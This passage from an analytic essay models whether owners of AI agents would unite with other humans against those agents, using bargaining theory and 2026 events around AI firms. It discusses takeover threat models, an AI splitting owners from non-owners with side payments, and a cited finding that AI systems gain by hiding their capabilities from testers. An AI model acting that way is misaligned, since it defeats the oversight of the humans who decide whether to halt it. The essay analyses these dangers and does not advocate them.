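An owner could use the same argument. If an owner and its agent also kept two voices, H would get 4 − *t*/3, which is 1 less than it gets when the agent bargains for itself, however low *t* is. Ownership would then hurt non-owners at every level of independence. In court or in a wage negotiation, a firm and its software would probably count as one party. But an owner that used thousands of agents to negotiate thousands of contracts might in practice get many more turns to propose terms than the people on the other side.

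### Many owners and many non-owners

Several firms own competing agents, while the single owner in the example is closer to a monopolist. Shapley's market for gloves shows how competition changes the division. A right glove and a left glove are worth a dollar as a pair and nothing apart. If one person holds each glove, they get 50 cents each. If a second person also has a right glove, the holder of the left glove gets about 67 cents and the two rivals get about 17 cents each. Two rival owners who both need the same non-owners would similarly lose much of their advantage. They would also have a reason to merge, since merging would raise the rivals' combined share in the glove example from about 33 cents to 50.

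The example assumes that H is a single party, but non-owners far outnumber owners. In the glove market, one person facing eight holders of the other glove gets about 89 cents, and the eight get about 1.4 cents each. Shapley also analyzes a landlord whose crop depends on how many peasants work the field. The landlord gets the average of the crops that 0, 1, 2 and so on up to all of the peasants would produce. That average is half the harvest if every peasant adds the same amount, and nearly all of it if the first few peasants can bring in nearly all of it. If agents left work for only a few non-owners, non-owners bargaining separately would probably do worse than H does in the example.

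### Force and uncertainty

The parties in the example can only withhold cooperation. Suppose the agent could also disrupt the owner's business so that O and H made only 3 without the agent. The agent's share would rise from 2 + *t*/6 to 3 + *t*/6, and the threshold at which humans gain by forming a bloc would rise from 6 to 9. The ability to sabotage the business would thus raise the agent's income and make it harder for humans to gain by uniting.

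Force could work for non-owners as well. If a government acting for them could credibly threaten to stop O and A from producing without them, the bargain would go as if *t* were 0, and non-owners would get 6 under ownership even when the technology allowed a *t* of 9. But these figures assume that a party loses nothing by carrying out a threat. Shapley warns that the simple calculation makes the threatened side look too weak when the other side would lose a lot by carrying out its threat, and Harsanyi developed a correction for such cases. Shapley's method also assumes that everyone values money on the same scale and can transfer it freely, which is doubtful for an AI agent whose goals have little to do with money.

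The example also assumes no uncertainty. Everyone knows *t*, and the parties always agree and produce the full 12. Vidal-Puga discusses a three-person economy, devised by Krasa, Temimi and Yannelis, in which private information reverses the result. With full information, two of the players could make 2.5 together, and each got 40/32 by uniting instead of 39/32 alone. When each knew things the other did not, they could make only 2 together, and uniting lowered each one's share from 109/96 to 108/96. A human bloc might face the same problem if an owner knows much more than non-owners about what its agents can do.

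Uncertainty can also strengthen a bloc. According to *Hanging Together or Being Hung Separately*, an outsider who negotiates with an intergovernmental group demands less if the group needs unanimous consent to accept and information is incomplete. Presumably the outsider's offer has to satisfy even the most reluctant member. But the same rule may lead to more inefficient outcomes, which cannot happen in the example because its parties always agree.

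People may also unite when theory predicts they won't. In *Decentralized or Collective Bargaining in a Strategy Experiment*, two players could bargain with a third either separately or as a joint venture. The theory predicted separate bargaining, because only one of the two would gain from joining, yet a significant number of pairs bargained collectively. Collective bargaining did not significantly change the pair's payoffs, but it lowered the third player's.

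## Would owners side with other humans against AI agents?

When the owner O and its agent can produce 9 of the 12 units without anyone else (*t* = 9), O gets 10.5 and the non-owners H get 1.5. O has no reason to join a human bloc, because the bloc would win only 9 for O and H together. Humans could instead stop using the agent.

### Joint refusal

If the owner and the non-owners together decline to run or deal with the agent, they still have the business that employs only people. That business makes 6. Neither side can produce anything without the other, so an equal split gives each side 3.

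| | O | H | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| O runs the agent and H deals with O | 10.5 | 1.5 | 12 |
| O and H both refuse | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| H refuses alone | 9 | 0 | 9 |

If the non-owners (H) and the owner (O) both refused to work with the agent, H's income would double and O would lose 7.5. H couldn't make up that loss, because O would still be 4.5 short even if it received everything the business made. If H refused alone, O and the agent would carry on and make 9, so H would lose all its income and O would lose a seventh.

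At other levels of independence, O still gets at least 6 from running the agent, so O never wants a refusal. H gets 6 − *t*/2 by dealing with O, which is less than 3 only when *t* is above 6. So as long as only income is at stake, either nobody wants a refusal or only the non-owners do.

### A danger that owners share

The main reply is that owners are human too, and an agent that escaped control could ruin or kill them along with everyone else. To include this in the example, let *q* be the chance that running the agent ends in a loss of control. If that happens, O and H earn nothing and each suffers a loss of 100. O's expected payoff from running the agent is then

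10.5 × (1 − *q*) − 100*q* = 10.5 − 110.5*q*.

O is guaranteed 3 by refusing, so O prefers refusal only if *q* exceeds 7.5/110.5, or about 6.8%. H prefers refusal at any *q*, because H expects 1.5 − 101.5*q* from dealing with O, which is below 3 even when *q* is zero.

The reply is right that a big enough danger would lead owners to side with other humans. But an owner would accept some dangers that are terrible for everyone else. At *q* = 5%, O expects to gain about 5 from running the agent, and H expects to lose 3.6. Together they would have 6 if they refused and 1.4 if they didn't, so H could pay O 2.5 to stop, and both would be better off. Such a payment can work once *q* passes 6/212, or about 2.8%. Below that, O gains more from running the agent than H loses.

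The loss of 100 is an invented number, and the threshold depends heavily on it. If O stood to lose 1,000 from a loss of control, it would refuse at a *q* of about 0.7%. If O stood to lose only 20, perhaps because it expected to sell its shares before anything went wrong, it would accept a risk of up to 25%.

An owner also has to find out how large *q* is. In *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, Mohseni (2026) models an AI that humans would halt if they knew how capable it was. The AI does better by hiding its capability if hiding is easy enough and highly capable systems are not too common. Aligned and misaligned systems both have this incentive, so tests don't reveal which systems humans should halt. An owner who relied on those tests could easily underestimate *q*.

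The calculation also assumes that O can remove the danger by stopping, but several firms run competing agents. Suppose ten owners each have a business like O's, and each agent contributes a tenth of the total danger. An owner who stops alone earns 3 but still faces nine-tenths of *q*. Stopping alone is worth 3 − 92.7*q*, which beats carrying on only if *q* is above 42%. At *q* = 20%, each owner would have 3 if all ten stopped. If all ten carry on, each expects to lose 11.6, but an owner who stopped alone would expect to lose 15.5. All ten would therefore prefer a general halt, but each has reason to keep going. This is a prisoner's dilemma, like the one Salib and Goldstein describe between humans and AI systems.

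### Who keeps leverage over AI

Owners and other humans may not stand to lose the same amount. Mohseni's model divides one unit of resources between humans and an AI, and compares what humans get with what they had before AI existed. If bargaining fails, humans can end up with less than they had before, even without a war, for example because the AI outbids them for land and energy. An AI that doesn't care about humans leaves them resources only if it needs something they supply or they could harm it.

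An AI's need for humans doesn't give a particular group bargaining power if another group can do the same work. Suppose the AI needs one of two towns to maintain its power plants, and the work is worth 10 to it. Each town had an income of 5 before AI and would have 2 without the contract. If one town asks for 8, the other can ask for 7, and they keep undercutting each other until the price is 2. Both towns then have 2, even though the AI can't do without the work. Mohseni's Proposition 8 proves that groups the AI can substitute for one another get only their disagreement payoff, which is what they would have without a deal.

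The proof assumes that the suppliers are identical and don't fix a price together, and that the AI needs only one of them and doesn't care about humans. If the suppliers differ only in what they would get without a deal, the winning supplier still gets no more than the second-lowest of those amounts.

Proposition 8 gives people a reason to unite, since a coalition that controlled the whole supply could charge much more. It doesn't imply that the coalition should include everyone. Several cloud companies with similar data centres could undercut one another just as the towns do. They could prevent this by agreeing on a common price, and people who own no data centres would add nothing to that agreement.

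Mohseni also computes an example in which an elite, 5% of the population, controls what the AI depends on, such as chips and their supply chain. The AI's independence runs from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means it could produce half as much without human inputs as with them. Alignment, also from 0 to 1, is the weight the AI places on human welfare as opposed to its own goal. Mohseni calculates how aligned the AI must be for each group to stay as well off as it was before AI.

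| AI's independence from humans | Alignment the elite needs | Alignment everyone else needs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.96 |

The elite needs no alignment until independence passes 0.92. If an owner's position is like the elite's, the owner has little reason to help restrain AI agents for most of the time that other people are losing bargaining power. By the time the owner wants allies, those people would have little left to withhold from the AI.

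This result depends heavily on Mohseni's assumptions. The elite has a bargaining weight of 0.35 and would lose 20% of its pre-AI welfare if bargaining failed. The other 95% of people have a weight of 0.15 and would lose 80%. When Mohseni gives them the elite's weight and losses, they need no alignment at an independence of 0.5. Proposition 8 gives some support to the difference in weights, because workers are easier to replace than a sole supplier of chips. The difference in losses is just an assumption, though smaller losses seem plausible for people who have savings and can move. The alignment numbers also depend on the units in which the model measures welfare.

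The elite is also narrower than the group of people with a stake in AI agents. It might include a chip company or a large cloud company. Ordinary savers control nothing that the AI needs, so they are in the same position as the other 95%.

The AI in Mohseni's model has goals of its own. If AI agents remain tools, the people who control them take that AI's place, and alignment means how much those people care about everyone else.

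### How a third party divides a group

People who would gain from a joint refusal might still fail to organize one, and someone who would lose from it can make failure more likely. Posner, Spier and Vermeule (2010) analyze this in *Divide and Conquer* using two standard games. One is the stag hunt, in which everyone does best if all cooperate, but cooperating alone is worse than playing safe. The other is an indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which a player who cheats today may lose the others' cooperation later.

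Posner and colleagues then add a third party that cooperation would harm, and consider how it might sabotage communication, pay bribes or impose penalties. H's payoffs can illustrate how these tactics work in a stag hunt between two groups of non-owners, where the owner has to stop only if both groups refuse to deal with it. Each group gets 3 if both refuse, 1.5 if it deals with the owner, and 0 if it refuses alone. A group should refuse only if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to refuse too.

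The owner can exploit that doubt. If the owner keeps the groups from talking, each may put the other's chance of refusing below 50%, and the joint refusal fails although both wanted it. If the owner offers one group a little over 1.5 for dealing, that group does better by accepting, regardless of what the other does. The other group then has to give in without payment, because refusing alone would leave it with nothing. A fine of more than 1.5 for refusing would also work, if the owner could impose it.

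An agent with its own goals could divide O from H in a similar way if it were free to keep its income. It gets nothing while humans refuse to use it. H would lose 1.5 if O abandoned the refusal, so H would pay O at most that much to continue, which would raise O's income to 4.5. The agent and O would have 10.5 between them if they worked together, so the agent could offer O 5 and keep 5.5. Under present law no such offer is necessary, because O already receives everything the agent earns.

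Dividing a group isn't always harmful. Posner and colleagues apply their analysis to antitrust law as well as to labour law and imperialism, and consider when dividing a group raises social welfare. If the cloud companies fixed a common price, a regulator that persuaded one of them to break the agreement would be dividing them to benefit their customers.

### Disunity among opponents of AI

*Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) models a conflict between a movement that wants to restrict AI to helping workers and a rival movement that wants AI to replace them freely. The restricting movement has *m* parts and its rival has *n*. They fight a series of contests, and the restricting movement wins overall if it gets *n* victories ahead and loses if it falls *m* behind.

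Each side divides its strength equally among its parts, with *m* parts in the restricting movement and *n* in the rival. If the rival has *s* times as much total strength, the movement's odds in each contest are *n* to *sm*. With *s* = 4 and *n* = 10, a united movement wins overall 60% of the time. Splitting it into two parts lowers that to 39%, and splitting it into five lowers it to about 0.1%. Division can help against a weak rival, because a movement with two parts survives its first defeat. At *s* = 0.5, a movement in two parts wins 99% of the time, compared with 95% for a united one. Park and Tegmark prove that complete unity is best once the rival is strong enough.

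Members of the restricting movement then decide whether to unite. To do so, each bears a cost *c* now, and each receives a benefit *b* in every later period if the movement wins. Any member can veto the plan. With the rival at *s* = 4, merging two parts into one raises the chance of winning by about 21 percentage points. A member who discounts the future at 5% per period will agree if *b* is at least 24% of *c*. At 50%, *b* would have to be three times *c*.

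Members therefore tend to hold back if they are short-sighted, underestimate how much AI will harm them, or think the movement will win or lose whatever they do. Park and Tegmark call a member "collaborationist" if the member expects to gain from the movement's defeat, which makes *b* negative. Such a member would use the veto even if joining required no sacrifice, so the size of the sacrifice and the member's patience no longer matter.

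An owner can lose from a refusal even if it succeeds. In the refusal example, O's gain from a successful refusal is 3 − (10.5 − 110.5*q*), or 110.5*q* − 7.5, which is negative when *q* is below 6.8%. Informing owners about the danger could change their position, but making the refusal cheaper or easier to join could not.

Park and Tegmark mainly consider a division between people whose work AI is already replacing and people who will lose theirs later, so their model applies less to owners than its result on collaborators might suggest. The veto also matters a great deal, because a refusal to run agents needs the consent of whoever controls them, unless a government forces those people to stop. A protest movement can go ahead without the investors who oppose it.

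Park and Tegmark rely mostly on historical examples as evidence. In one, packaging companies and their associates founded Keep America Beautiful, an anti-litter organization that treated waste as a matter of individual behaviour. This separated environmentalists who wanted to clean up litter from those who wanted companies to produce less packaging. Such cases show that businesses do divide their opponents, but don't test the model's predictions about which members will hold back.

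### Acting as individuals

A group can also fail to defend itself when nobody is trying to divide it. Matthew Barnett, who writes about the economics of AI, makes this argument by comparing humans with the European aristocracy of the eighteenth century. Aristocrats could in theory have held back the industrial revolution to preserve their power, perhaps for several decades. But they were individuals, and many of them gained from industrial reforms. Some became industrialists and made fortunes. Barnett expects humans to respond to AI in the same way, since most of them will benefit individually from bringing it into the economy. (He adds that a peaceful loss of human dominance need not be a bad thing.)

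The example partly supports Barnett. O does better with the agent than without it, and H does too when independence is low. At *t* = 9, however, H gets only half of what a joint refusal would give it, so not everyone gains. Barnett may still be right about how people will behave. A non-owner who refuses alone gets nothing, while one who deals with the owner gets something, so each may willingly deal even if the resulting change leaves most of them worse off.

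Aristocrats who kept their land and missed the growth in factories and railways became less important, but in countries where the change was peaceful they usually kept enough to live on. Their loss resembles a fall in H's share of income more than a loss of control in which everyone loses 100. Barnett separately argues that *q* is small because an AI that no longer needs humans also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni accepts this for an AI with limited goals if humans care only about consumption. But an AI whose goals can absorb any amount of resources would still want what humans have, and people may also want to keep the ability to correct it.

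### The conquest of Mexico

Between 1519 and 1521, a Spanish expedition under Hernán Cortés overthrew the Aztec empire with the help of other peoples in the region. In AI Impacts' *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Daniel Kokotajlo treats this as a precedent for an AI takeover. Cortés landed with about 500 men, but by the final assault on the capital, Tenochtitlan, he had about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 native warriors. Kokotajlo concludes that a conflict over AI might set humans against other humans with AI advisers, rather than humans against robots, and the advisers could end up in charge after their side won.

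Cortés's most important ally was Tlaxcala, a state east of Tenochtitlan. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo describes how Tlaxcala resisted the Aztec empire for decades and fought the Spaniards before joining them. It then supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, along with food, shelter and knowledge of the country. About 20 Indigenous soldiers marched with each Spaniard by the time they reached Tenochtitlan, according to an estimate by the art historian Barbara Mundy reported by LAist.

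Carballo rejects the old charge that the Tlaxcalans were traitors to their people. They had no common side to betray, because the Aztecs were their enemies and "Native people" was not a political group they belonged to. He also explains that they did not expect Spain to rule them directly because victorious states in the region normally taxed the peoples they defeated and left their politics and religion largely alone.

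Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards later broke their treaties and betrayed their allies. Tlaxcala was weaker than the Spaniards after the victory, but it still gained something from having helped them. According to *Tlaxcala Under Spanish Rule*, its council used its record in the war to lobby the Spanish crown for privileges, and Carballo reports that it pressed for semi-autonomy for the rest of the sixteenth century. In the El País interview *Andrea Martinez Baracs, historian*, Martínez Baracs calls the relationship both an alliance and a form of subordination.

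Kokotajlo warns that he is not a historian and that a few cases prove nothing about AI. He chose three successful conquests, which can't show how often such attempts fail. Readers also objected that smallpox and other diseases explain much of what happened in the Americas. He first conceded that conquests like these might require a time of chaos, then withdrew that concession after reading three long histories. His third case gives him some support, because Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal without the help of a plague. Albuquerque too relied on local allies.

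The comparison is weakest on ownership. An AI firm has a legal right to its agents' earnings, can switch them off and can examine how they work, whereas Tlaxcala had no such powers over the Spaniards. Owners and other citizens also live under the same governments and usually have no history of war with one another, so an owner would need a stronger reason than Tlaxcala had to side with an outsider. The risk of misjudging a new partner does carry over, because a firm that expects its agents to remain profitable servants could be as wrong about their aims as Tlaxcala was about Spain's.

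Tlaxcala's position was in some ways closer to that of non-owners. The Aztec Empire's rulers had the most to lose from the Spanish, and the people who joined Cortés had gained least from the existing order. If AI agents one day look for human allies, they may find them among people who own no agents and resent the firms that do.

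## How have AI firms and investors acted when their interests and the public's diverged?

Competition can make an owner who fears losing control of AI agents behave like one who cares only about income. In the example with ten competing owners, both kinds keep running their agents when the chance of a loss of control is between 6.8% and 42%, although the worried owner would prefer everyone to stop. The two are likely to differ in whether they support rules that bind everyone and in how much they give up to get them.

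### Campaign money

The 2026 midterms were the first US general election in which AI money played a large part. Most of it came through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate with them. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes two rival networks: Leading the Future, which wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws, and Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, adds a third camp, which tries to make the industry's money a liability for candidates who receive it.

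| Groups | Main sources of money | General election results |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife Anna, $25 million | Lost three competitive races; won mostly safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, $40 million to an affiliated nonprofit; smaller gifts from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its researchers | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
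| Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together | AI-industry employees, teachers' unions, Democratic donors | All ten candidates they opposed lost |

Gage counts $27.9 million of spending by Leading the Future and its allies, less than the $44.4 million by groups that favour more regulation. These figures cover only what super PACs report spending on federal races. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that Leading the Future also funded a group backing a candidate for governor of Florida. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) reports that the network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, and that a watchdog alleges this broke disclosure rules.

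The biggest fight was over Alex Bores, a New York legislator who co-wrote the RAISE Act, a state law on the most capable AI models. When he ran for Congress, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. He lost the June primary to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety.

Leading the Future thus helped defeat one supporter of regulation, but another won. The spending makes more sense as a threat to other legislators. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, traces the method to the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC built a large fund and used it to punish candidates who opposed the rules the industry wanted. Such a threat can give owners leverage even in races where they spend nothing.

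The threat looked weaker by November. Sledge calculates that only 5% of the two networks' direct spending went to contested general election races. Among those races, Leading the Future spent the most supporting Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. The press reported $4.8 million, while Gage finds $3.2 million in federal filings. Graham lost to a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects members of Congress to fear the industry's groups less, and AI companies to soften their opposition to regulation as a result.

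It's hard to separate any of this from a very good year for Democrats, who flipped more than 40 House seats. Public First's Republicans mostly lost too, and most of the candidates the third camp opposed were Republicans. Polls also differ on how much voters cared. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but in a survey that Fortune (2026) reported in June, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues. Local ballot measures on data centres are better evidence because each covered a single issue, and voters went against the industry in 40 of 41. Non-owners could win these votes with a majority, without any owner's consent.

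The donors to Leading the Future behaved as the theory of a separate owner interest predicts. They may believe that fast development is good for everybody, and according to Gage, they think regulation protects established firms and helps China. But the policies they favour would also protect their investments, and they did not always argue for those policies in public. The Texas Tribune (2026) describes an advertisement from the network's Republican arm that promoted a congressional candidate as a "Trump conservative" and never mentioned AI. He won his primary. The advertisers may have thought the issue would lose votes, or only that primary voters cared more about other things.

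### Lobbying on AI bills

In June 2025 the Financial Times reported that lobbyists acting for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were urging the US Senate to ban states from regulating AI for ten years. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, publicly opposed the ban, and the Senate rejected it by 99 votes to 1. Amazon and Google already held large stakes in Anthropic, but they posed little threat to Amodei's position because their shares carried no votes.

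California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires developers of the most capable models to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Anthropic endorsed the bill. OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had signed up to comparable federal or European arrangements, which would have reduced the state's control over them. The endorsement is only weak evidence that Anthropic would put safety before profit, because it had already published such a plan in 2023 and the law added little to its costs, but more to those of rivals that had done less.

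New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to the California law. Leading the Future still spent heavily against Bores the following spring, when defeating him could no longer stop the bill. The spending is consistent with an attempt to deter future bills.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to stricter safeguards if a model became capable enough to be dangerous, for example by helping people make biological weapons. If Anthropic could not put those safeguards in place, it would pause. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause even if competitors did not.

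Anthropic gave three reasons. Tests could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade others to act. The US government had turned from safety rules towards competitiveness. A single company might be unable to achieve some of the safeguards required at higher levels. The company cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

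The later text of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes a "collective action problem" in which, if one developer paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME, in an interview quoted by Semafor, that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

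An owner whose estimate of *q* lies between 6.8% and 42% would reason this way, but an owner who had no intention of stopping at any *q* would say the same thing. The company kept its promise while the burden was manageable. In May 2025 it introduced the strictest safeguards it had defined in detail, by its own account "at reasonable costs". It dropped the promise before it faced the situation it fears, in which one developer pauses while the rest go on. The policy acknowledges that this situation "has not yet arisen". In the month the company dropped the promise, investors put $30 billion into it. Nothing suggests that they asked for the change, but a pause would have cut into the revenue they were paying for.

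Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, reports that many close observers saw a broken promise, and that some concluded that no laboratory's safety commitments were worth anything. In a statement published on 18 November, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The statement's organisers also cite the February decision. The Next Web, in *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), reports that the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so some presumably object to the racing and others to the warnings.

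Anthropic did not entirely give up the idea of stopping. It says it will follow its stricter recommendations for the whole industry when it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. A conditional promise like this can work where an unconditional one fails. Suppose nine of the ten owners at *q* = 20% promise to stop only if the tenth does too. If the tenth refuses, the others carry on and it expects to lose 11.6. If it joins, it gets 3, so it should join.

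But the tenth owner would do even better by pretending to stop. If the other nine stopped and it secretly continued, only a tenth of the danger would remain, and its expected payoff would be 10.5 − 11.05 × 0.2, or about 8.3. Conditional promises therefore need a way for rivals to check on one another, and the rivals would have to talk to set one up.

### The antitrust dispute

Competition law makes such talks risky, because an agreement among competitors to produce less is usually a cartel and customers can sue over it. In 2026 Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that AI companies could discuss safety. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. On 18 September chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement, according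 to the Associated Press's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (2026).

The subscribers have a serious worry, whatever the merits of their case. A joint refusal and a cartel both begin with rivals agreeing to hold something back. In the refusal example, O's income falls from 10.5 to 3, whereas rival owners who restrict supply to raise prices expect to earn more at their customers' expense. An agreement to delay the most dangerous models while selling the existing ones at higher prices could combine the two. A waiver would be easier to defend if it covered only safety tests and the timing of particular models, not prices or customers. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

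The plaintiffs also don't fit a simple division between owners and everyone else, because they are customers who went to court to keep owners from slowing down. A handful of plaintiffs can't speak for the public, but a slower industry would have drawbacks for its users, and a human bloc would have to persuade them to accept those drawbacks.

The calls for a slowdown are weaker evidence about owners than they seem. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators. That may well be true, but it also means that calling for a slowdown commits them to nothing. Meanwhile, Anthropic took on roughly $800 billion of computing commitments that make sense only if its business keeps growing. The request for a waiver is somewhat better evidence, because an owner that wanted only to continue would have little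 use for one unless it hoped for a legal cartel.

### Holding back a model

Anthropic acted alone in April 2026, when it decided not to put its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, on general sale. It cited a leap in the model's hacking ability and gave selected organisations access so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model.

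The ten-owner example suggests why the company would hold back here but not promise a general pause. An owner who causes a tenth of the danger achieves little by stopping, but one whose agent is far ahead causes most of the danger. If O's agent accounted for 80% of the danger, stopping alone would be worthwhile for O once *q* passed about 8%, instead of 42%. The research group Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), judged the model about seven months ahead of the trend in exploiting software flaws. Anthropic could therefore prevent much of the harm by itself for a while.

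The restriction cost Anthropic about two months of general sales of its best model. It may have earned some of that back, because the organisations that received access were potential customers and withholding a model as too dangerous advertises its abilities. Epoch AI found it unclear how much the model helped in practice with discovering flaws, as opposed to exploiting them. Anthropic would also have faced lawsuits and a damaged reputation if criminals had used the model in a large attack. Its decision is therefore consistent both with concern for the public and with protecting its own long-term income. Under either explanation, the danger to others was also a financial risk to Anthropic, and the company acted on it.

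The government also influenced the safeguards. The United States lifted export controls on the Mythos and Fable models after Anthropic added more safeguards (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*), so at least some of the company's later caution benefited it commercially.

### Owners against owners

Owners with different business interests funded opposite sides in the midterms. Leading the Future's donors include investors in many AI companies, for whom fifty sets of state rules would be expensive. Anthropic already runs the safety programmes that the proposed laws would require. Leading the Future's supporters argue that regulation protects firms like Anthropic from smaller rivals, and they may be partly right. Anthropic's gifts are consistent with both concern for safety and self-interest. They were also cheap for the company, which makes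 $40 million in about five hours at its revenue rate for the third quarter of 2026. Sledge says Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending its money on elections.

Non-owners can benefit from such a split without trusting either side's motives. Public First's $15 million gave Bores far more advertising than he could have paid for himself, much as a second owner of a right glove helps the owner of the left one. But the help lasts only as long as the owners' interests differ. If the industry settled on one federal standard that suited all the large developers, both networks could support it.

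Publishers' lawsuits divide owners in another way. Anthropic settled claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, and a court gave final approval in July 2026. The combined suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November. In September a federal appeals court ruled that ROSS Intelligence's use of Westlaw case summaries to train a legal search tool was not fair use (The Rio Times, *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training*, 2026). Westlaw's owner, Thomson Reuters, also sells AI tools. These disputes are about who is paid for the material used to train AI, and a publisher that wins a licence fee gains a stake in the agents' success.

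Employees' actions are harder to explain by income. Gage lists staff at Anthropic and OpenAI among the donors to Dream NYC, a group allied with Public First. Anthropic's employees could expect the rules to help their firm, but OpenAI's were giving to the side their company's president opposed. The Guardrails Alliance draws on AI-industry employees and unions of teachers and professors. It is a small human bloc in which people who probably hold shares in AI companies work with people who mostly don't.

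It is less certain how much they would give up for restraint. Amodei's personal gift of $1 million is about 0.005% of a co-founder's stake in Anthropic, and an employee can support stricter rules while still building the models and collecting shares. The donations show that some people with a stake want restraint imposed on everyone, including themselves, but none of them had to choose between that restraint and their stake.

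## Does a personal stake change how people bargain and vote?

People who own AI firms or work for them chose to do so, and many probably liked the technology already, so their donations and lobbying can't show whether holding a stake changed their views. Testing that takes an experiment that assigns stakes at random. The closest experiments so far either vary who receives the money an AI earns in a bargaining game, or give voters shares and track how they vote.

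### When an AI's earnings go to a person

*Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reports an experiment with 78 people at the University of Osaka, two-thirds of them undergraduates. Each participant played ten rounds of a game in which two players divide 100 points. Player 1 makes an offer. If Player 2 refuses, Player 2 makes a counteroffer, and if Player 1 refuses that, Player 1 makes a last offer. If Player 2 refuses that too, both get nothing. At each new stage, Player 1's points lose 40% of their value and Player 2's lose 60%.

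This puts Player 2 in a weak position. In the last stage, a Player 2 who cared only about money would accept almost nothing, so Player 1 could expect about 100 points, worth 36 after two delays. In the second stage, Player 2 would therefore have to offer 60 points (60 × 0.6 = 36) and would keep 40, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16. Player 1 could foresee this and open with an offer of about 16, but hardly anyone offered so little.

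Fu and colleagues put 26 people in each of three groups. People in one group played each other, and those in the other two played OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The researchers told one of the AI groups that the AI's points would not count towards anyone's pay. In the other, chance decided whether participants were paid for their own points or for those an AI agent had won in the same role against someone else.

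| | Human opponent | AI, earnings go to nobody | AI, earnings may go to a participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by a human | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Share of unfair opening offers that humans accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Rounds that ended without a deal | 11 of 130 | 5 of 260 | 0 of 260 |

An offer counts as unfair if it gives the other player less than 50 points. GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of 40 in all but seven of the 260 rounds in which it moved first. Player 2 can't gain by refusing 40, because even all 100 points would be worth only 40 one stage later. Participants still refused 18 of 129 unfair offers when the AI's earnings went to nobody, but only 3 of 126 when the earnings might go to a participant.

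The evidence for this difference is weaker than the simplest test suggests. That test gives a probability of less than 0.1% that chance alone would produce so large a gap, but it treats every response as independent when each participant answered about five offers. A regression that allows for this gives a probability of about 2%. The gap amounts to 15 refusals in groups of 26 people.

A joint refusal of AI agents depends on people who will give up some income to say no. If the result holds more widely, non-owners might do so less often if they knew that an agent's earnings went to people like themselves, even if they received none of the money.

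### Concern for others, or a stake of one's own

The instructions told participants in the third group only that their own payment might depend on an AI agent's earnings. Participants had to work out for themselves that points they conceded to their AI opponent might go to another participant. Fu and colleagues deliberately left this out to avoid hinting at the behaviour they were looking for. Afterwards, 24 of the 26 participants said they had known, although the question itself stated the rule. Fifteen said it had not influenced their decisions much.

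The payment rule also changed who lost points when a participant refused an offer, and how many. Suppose a participant refuses 40 points, the round ends with no deal, and that round determines pay. When the AI's earnings went to nobody, the participant lost 40 points and no one else lost anything. Under the other rule, the participant's own points counted only half the time, so the participant lost an expected 20 points and other participants lost an expected 30, half of the AI's 60. People refused less under this rule even though they had less to lose themselves, which fits concern for the other participants.

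It also fits people feeling that they were on the same side as the AI agents. Participants could receive the earnings of another agent, but never those of the one they were bargaining with, so each stood to gain if everyone else was generous to the agents. A saver with an index fund is in a similar position when bargaining with one company's agent while owning small stakes in many other companies. A more mundane explanation is that people saw less point in bargaining hard in a round that might not count.

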